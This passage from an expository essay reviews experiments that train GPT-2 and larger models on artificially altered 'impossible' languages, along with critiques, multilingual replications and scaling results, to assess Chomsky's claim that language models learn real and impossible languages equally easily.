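Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the versions that were hard for GPT-2 are more complex or more random than English. Nine tokens can appear in 362,880 orders, and no learner could predict which one a random shuffle will produce. A fixed order for each sentence length is predictable in principle, but the learner has to discover a separate arbitrary order for every length. That would be difficult for any learner, so the difficulty doesn't show that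 GPT-2 has a human-like bias.

Bowers and Mitchell add that if a model learns even some impossible languages easily, it cannot be an adequate model of human learning. That standard is stricter than the essay's claim of "equal facility". A single consistent difference in difficulty is enough to refute that claim as a general statement, but a model could show that difference and still learn many languages that children could not.

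The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem in a 2025 article cited in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). Chomsky distinguished rules that count words from rules that follow the structure of a sentence, and Hunter argued that the experiment didn't compare the two. The control puts the ending right after the verb, which a learner could describe with either kind of rule. The ending is also closer to the verb in the control, and that alone could make the pattern easier to learn.

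A better control would move the verb ending just as far, but by a structural rule. For "He cleans the bookshelf every Saturday morning", a rule that counts four words gives "He clean the bookshelf every Saturday S morning", which splits a phrase. A structural rule could put the ending after the object, giving "He clean the bookshelf S every Saturday morning". Some objects are longer, so researchers could choose sentences in which the average distance is the same under both rules. If GPT-2 still learned the structural rule faster, that would be much better evidence of a human-like preference.

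Researchers also lack a measure of how impossible a language is. Kallini and colleagues arranged their versions on a scale, but Leivada, Montero and colleagues call the order arbitrary in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), because nothing specifies how many rules each version breaks or how serious each violation is. They consider strong claims in either direction premature. Kallini and colleagues agree that linguists have no accepted definition of an impossible language, and they invite critics to propose better examples.

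Another objection is that a model that learns a language slowly can still learn it. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on versions of English and Japanese that break common patterns of word order but that people might still be able to learn. The models learned these versions more slowly than the real languages but reached similar perplexity in the end. If universal grammar is an absolute limit on what children can acquire, a delay in a model doesn't reproduce it. But the essay used the word "facility", which means ease, so a consistent delay does count against the claim as written.

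### Twelve languages and then nine

Both English and GPT-2 might be special cases. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, kept the small GPT-2 but extended the test to 12 languages from four families: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian and Turkish. They used translations of the same sentences, about 10 million words in English, so that every network learned from the same content. They trained each network three times.

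Each real language had lower average perplexity than all nine of its altered versions at every checkpoint, with one exception. Italian with each pair of neighboring tokens swapped was slightly easier than ordinary Italian, though the difference was not statistically significant. In some languages, especially French, Italian and Portuguese, the differences became insignificant later in training.

The difference was less clear when all the languages were compared at once. GPT-2 had higher perplexity on ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled within groups of three tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate real from altered languages by their perplexities, and it scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-2 usually learned a language more easily than altered versions of the same language, but no single perplexity cutoff separated real languages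 from impossible ones.

Ziv and colleagues found much less difference. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways and compared the average height of the learning curves for the real and altered versions. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27, and many pairs of curves were nearly identical.

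The six alterations gave very different results. Swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. Reversing the whole sentence and swapping the first and third words each did so in only two. Across the other three alterations, learning was harder in 16 of 27 comparisons. Perplexity also varied much more from one real language to another than between a language and its altered versions. For example, unaltered Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages.

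### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of alterations. Eight of the nine that Yang and colleagues used were some kind of shuffle, and Kallini and colleagues had already found that shuffling does the most harm. Ziv and colleagues used more alterations that keep most neighboring words together. For example, swapping the first and third words leaves the rest of a long sentence unchanged, so even a learner with a strong bias toward real English might show almost no difference in perplexity.

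The studies also divided the text differently. Kallini and colleagues shuffled pieces of words, so the "books" and "lf" of "bookshelf" could end up far apart. Ziv and colleagues treated every word as a single token. This difference could account for some of the extra difficulty in the earlier study, because no one has proposed a human language that scatters the parts of its words around a sentence.

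Counting which curve is lower also gives a 1% difference the same weight as a 50% difference. Ziv and colleagues report about an hour of computing per network and 81 hours in total, enough for one run on each of their 81 sets of text. With a single run, chance could easily determine which of two nearly identical curves is lower.

Training settings may matter too. Kallini and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and Ziv and colleagues did not. The learning rate controls how much each step changes the parameters. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse their result, but they argue that if learning curves explained which languages exist, the explanation shouldn't depend on technical settings. That is a good argument against using GPT-2 to explain human language, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 learns real and impossible languages equally well.

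Studies disagree on whether completely reversed text is harder to learn than ordinary text. Jia and colleagues found a difference of about 1%, and Ziv and colleagues found reversed text easier in most languages. But Wang and Ma reported that a small GPT-2 had an average training penalty of 1.81 on reversed English and 0.83 on ordinary English. They trained only one network on each version, so their result cannot outweigh the others.

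Perplexity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Yang and colleagues rearranged words only within noun phrases, turning "She enjoyed the three fantastically interesting books a lot" into "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". No known language uses that order, yet the altered text had lower perplexity than the original in all four languages they tested, probably because the rule imposed one strict order, whereas real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

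They then gave each network pairs of sentences, one in the real order and one in the altered order, and checked how often it preferred the order it was trained on. Networks trained on either of two orders that no known language uses preferred their own order less reliably than those trained on the real languages. They had learned the altered order's rule less well, even though the altered text was more predictable overall.

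Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, tested networks trained on altered English. The networks' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones declined only gradually as the alterations became more severe. They did much worse at writing, and produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths. If people had the same difficulty, such a language might die out because its speakers could not produce enough good examples for their children to learn from. This would explain the absence of such languages without assuming that children can't learn their grammar.

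### Why neighboring words matter

Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learns a language more easily when words that help predict one another tend to be close together, a property called information locality. In "his very messy bookshelf", for example, "messy" comes just before "bookshelf". Reversing the whole sentence keeps the two words together, which may be why it makes learning only slightly harder. Shuffling the whole sentence can move them far apart.

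Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, found further signs of this preference. They took networks that Kallini and colleagues had trained on altered English and taught them to restore the original sentences. On short sentences from conversations, the networks exactly restored about 29% of partly reversed sentences, 23% of fully shuffled ones and 17% of those shuffled in groups of three. On longer sentences from books, they almost never restored fully shuffled text. Even when the networks got a sentence wrong, they tended to put related words closer together than the original had.

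In ordinary text, short-range connections are also much more common than long-range ones, so a network gets more training on them. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by inventing languages of six symbols. They generated several independent sequences and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each in turn. With three sequences, the nearest useful clue to any symbol is always three places back, and the two symbols just before it provide no information about it. The control language placed the same sequences one after another.

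They repeated this with two to nine sequences. GPT-2 eventually came within 1% of the lowest possible training penalty on every language, but it learned the interleaved ones more slowly, and the delay grew with the number of sequences. So distance slowed learning but did not prevent it, at least in these very simple languages.

The delay disappeared with DeBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that predicting from left to right may cause GPT-2's preference, although the two models also differ in other ways. People, too, hear and produce sentences in order, with limited memory of what came before. If the suggestion is right, autoregression gives the models one of their few known similarities to human learners, even though LeCun considers it their basic defect.

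However, locality does not separate possible from impossible languages the way Chomsky does. It explains why shuffled languages would be hard for both people and models, but not why no human language reverses its sentences or places an ending by counting words. Those rules keep most neighboring words together, and GPT-2 has much less trouble with them than with shuffling.

### What people can learn

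Comparing models with people requires knowing which languages people cannot learn, and there is little evidence on that. The best-known experiment is the 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues, in which Broca's area responded to the real rules of a foreign language but not to invented ones. But according to Futrell and Mahowald's *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the adults who took part learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one.

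If equal learning curves disqualified a system as a model of human learning, they would disqualify these adults too. A defender of Chomsky can reasonably reply that adults solve an impossible language as a puzzle, and that the mechanism they use is what matters. But then learning curves are the wrong test for models as well, and researchers would have to look inside the networks instead.

When Kallini and colleagues examined the inner workings of their GPT-2 models, they found that the models handled number agreement in the same way whether the ending followed the verb directly or came four words later. This is some evidence for Chomsky's view, since the human brain apparently treats the two kinds of rule differently. However, the test traced only whether the subject was singular or plural, so the models may have used a separate mechanism to count the words.

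The other classic study, by Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli in 1993, reported that its subject failed to learn invented rules that violate the principles of natural languages. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that it focused on a single person. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean raising children with only an impossible language. Kallini and Potts call that deeply unethical in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025). They add that adults in laboratory experiments are always influenced by the languages they already speak.

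Some researchers propose using models to study which languages are possible for people. They would first train models on closely matched pairs of possible and impossible languages. If the models proved reliable on these clear cases, researchers would use them to investigate doubtful ones. This risks circularity, because a model's difficulty with a language is evidence about people only if the model and people share the relevant limits, which is the point in dispute.

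### Which results would decide the matter

If the essay's claim means that models learn every impossible language as easily as a real one, it is false for small transformers. One reversible alteration that consistently slows learning is enough to refute it, and shuffling by a fixed rule has consistently slowed learning for GPT-2 in several studies. Even Ziv and colleagues, who found the least difference overall, found that swapping neighboring words made learning harder in eight of nine languages.

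The claim can also mean that models do not distinguish between languages where people do. Shuffled text does little to test this, because almost any learner would find it hard. A better test would compare rules that follow sentence structure with rules that count words, matched for distance, randomness and complexity, in many languages and with several training settings. Equal learning curves throughout would support Chomsky, and a consistent advantage for the structural rules would count against him. On this reading, the evidence so far tends to support him, since the differences are small for reversal and no study has found a clear boundary between real and impossible languages.

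Futrell and Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the 2024 experiment, argue that models show which general preferences help in learning a language, and that these may be matters of degree instead of absolute limits. They think researchers should ask about these preferences instead of whether models pass or fail. This is a more useful research question, but asking it means accepting that language models do not have the fixed boundary that Chomsky attributes to children.

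### Whether small models speak for large ones

Nearly all of these experiments used networks with thousands of times fewer parameters than the largest open models, so their results may not apply to current systems. Jia and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on altered versions of BabyLM. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
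|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Every other token first | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Reversed after a marker | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Verb ending four words later | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable, and that their results support Chomsky more than the earlier experiments did. Random order is the exception because it destroys information that no model can recover.

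Besides being larger, Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them on the altered versions. In this they were much like the adults in the brain-imaging study, who already had a language when they encountered the invented rules. A model already trained on English can learn how the altered text corresponds to English, rather than learning an impossible language from scratch.

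The Qwen results suggest that this head start mattered more than size. The increase for a fixed order was 58% for GPT-2 and 22% for the smallest Qwen model. Making Qwen 28 times larger lowered it only to 17%.

The choice of measure also affects how much the gap appears to shrink. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training penalty, so the same results can be expressed as penalties. A fixed order for each length added 0.46 to GPT-2's penalty of 3.15, or about 15%. For the largest Qwen model, it added 0.16 to a penalty of 0.90, or about 17%. As a share of the penalty, this gap did not shrink, whereas the gap for the verb ending four words later fell from about 9% to about 1%.

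These results therefore don't confirm Chomsky's prediction that better models will improve just as much on impossible languages. To test it, researchers would have to train large models of several sizes from random parameters, on ordinary text and on altered versions of it, and see whether the gap between the two narrows as the models get larger. This would cost far more than the experiments with GPT-2, because every altered version would need its own full training run.
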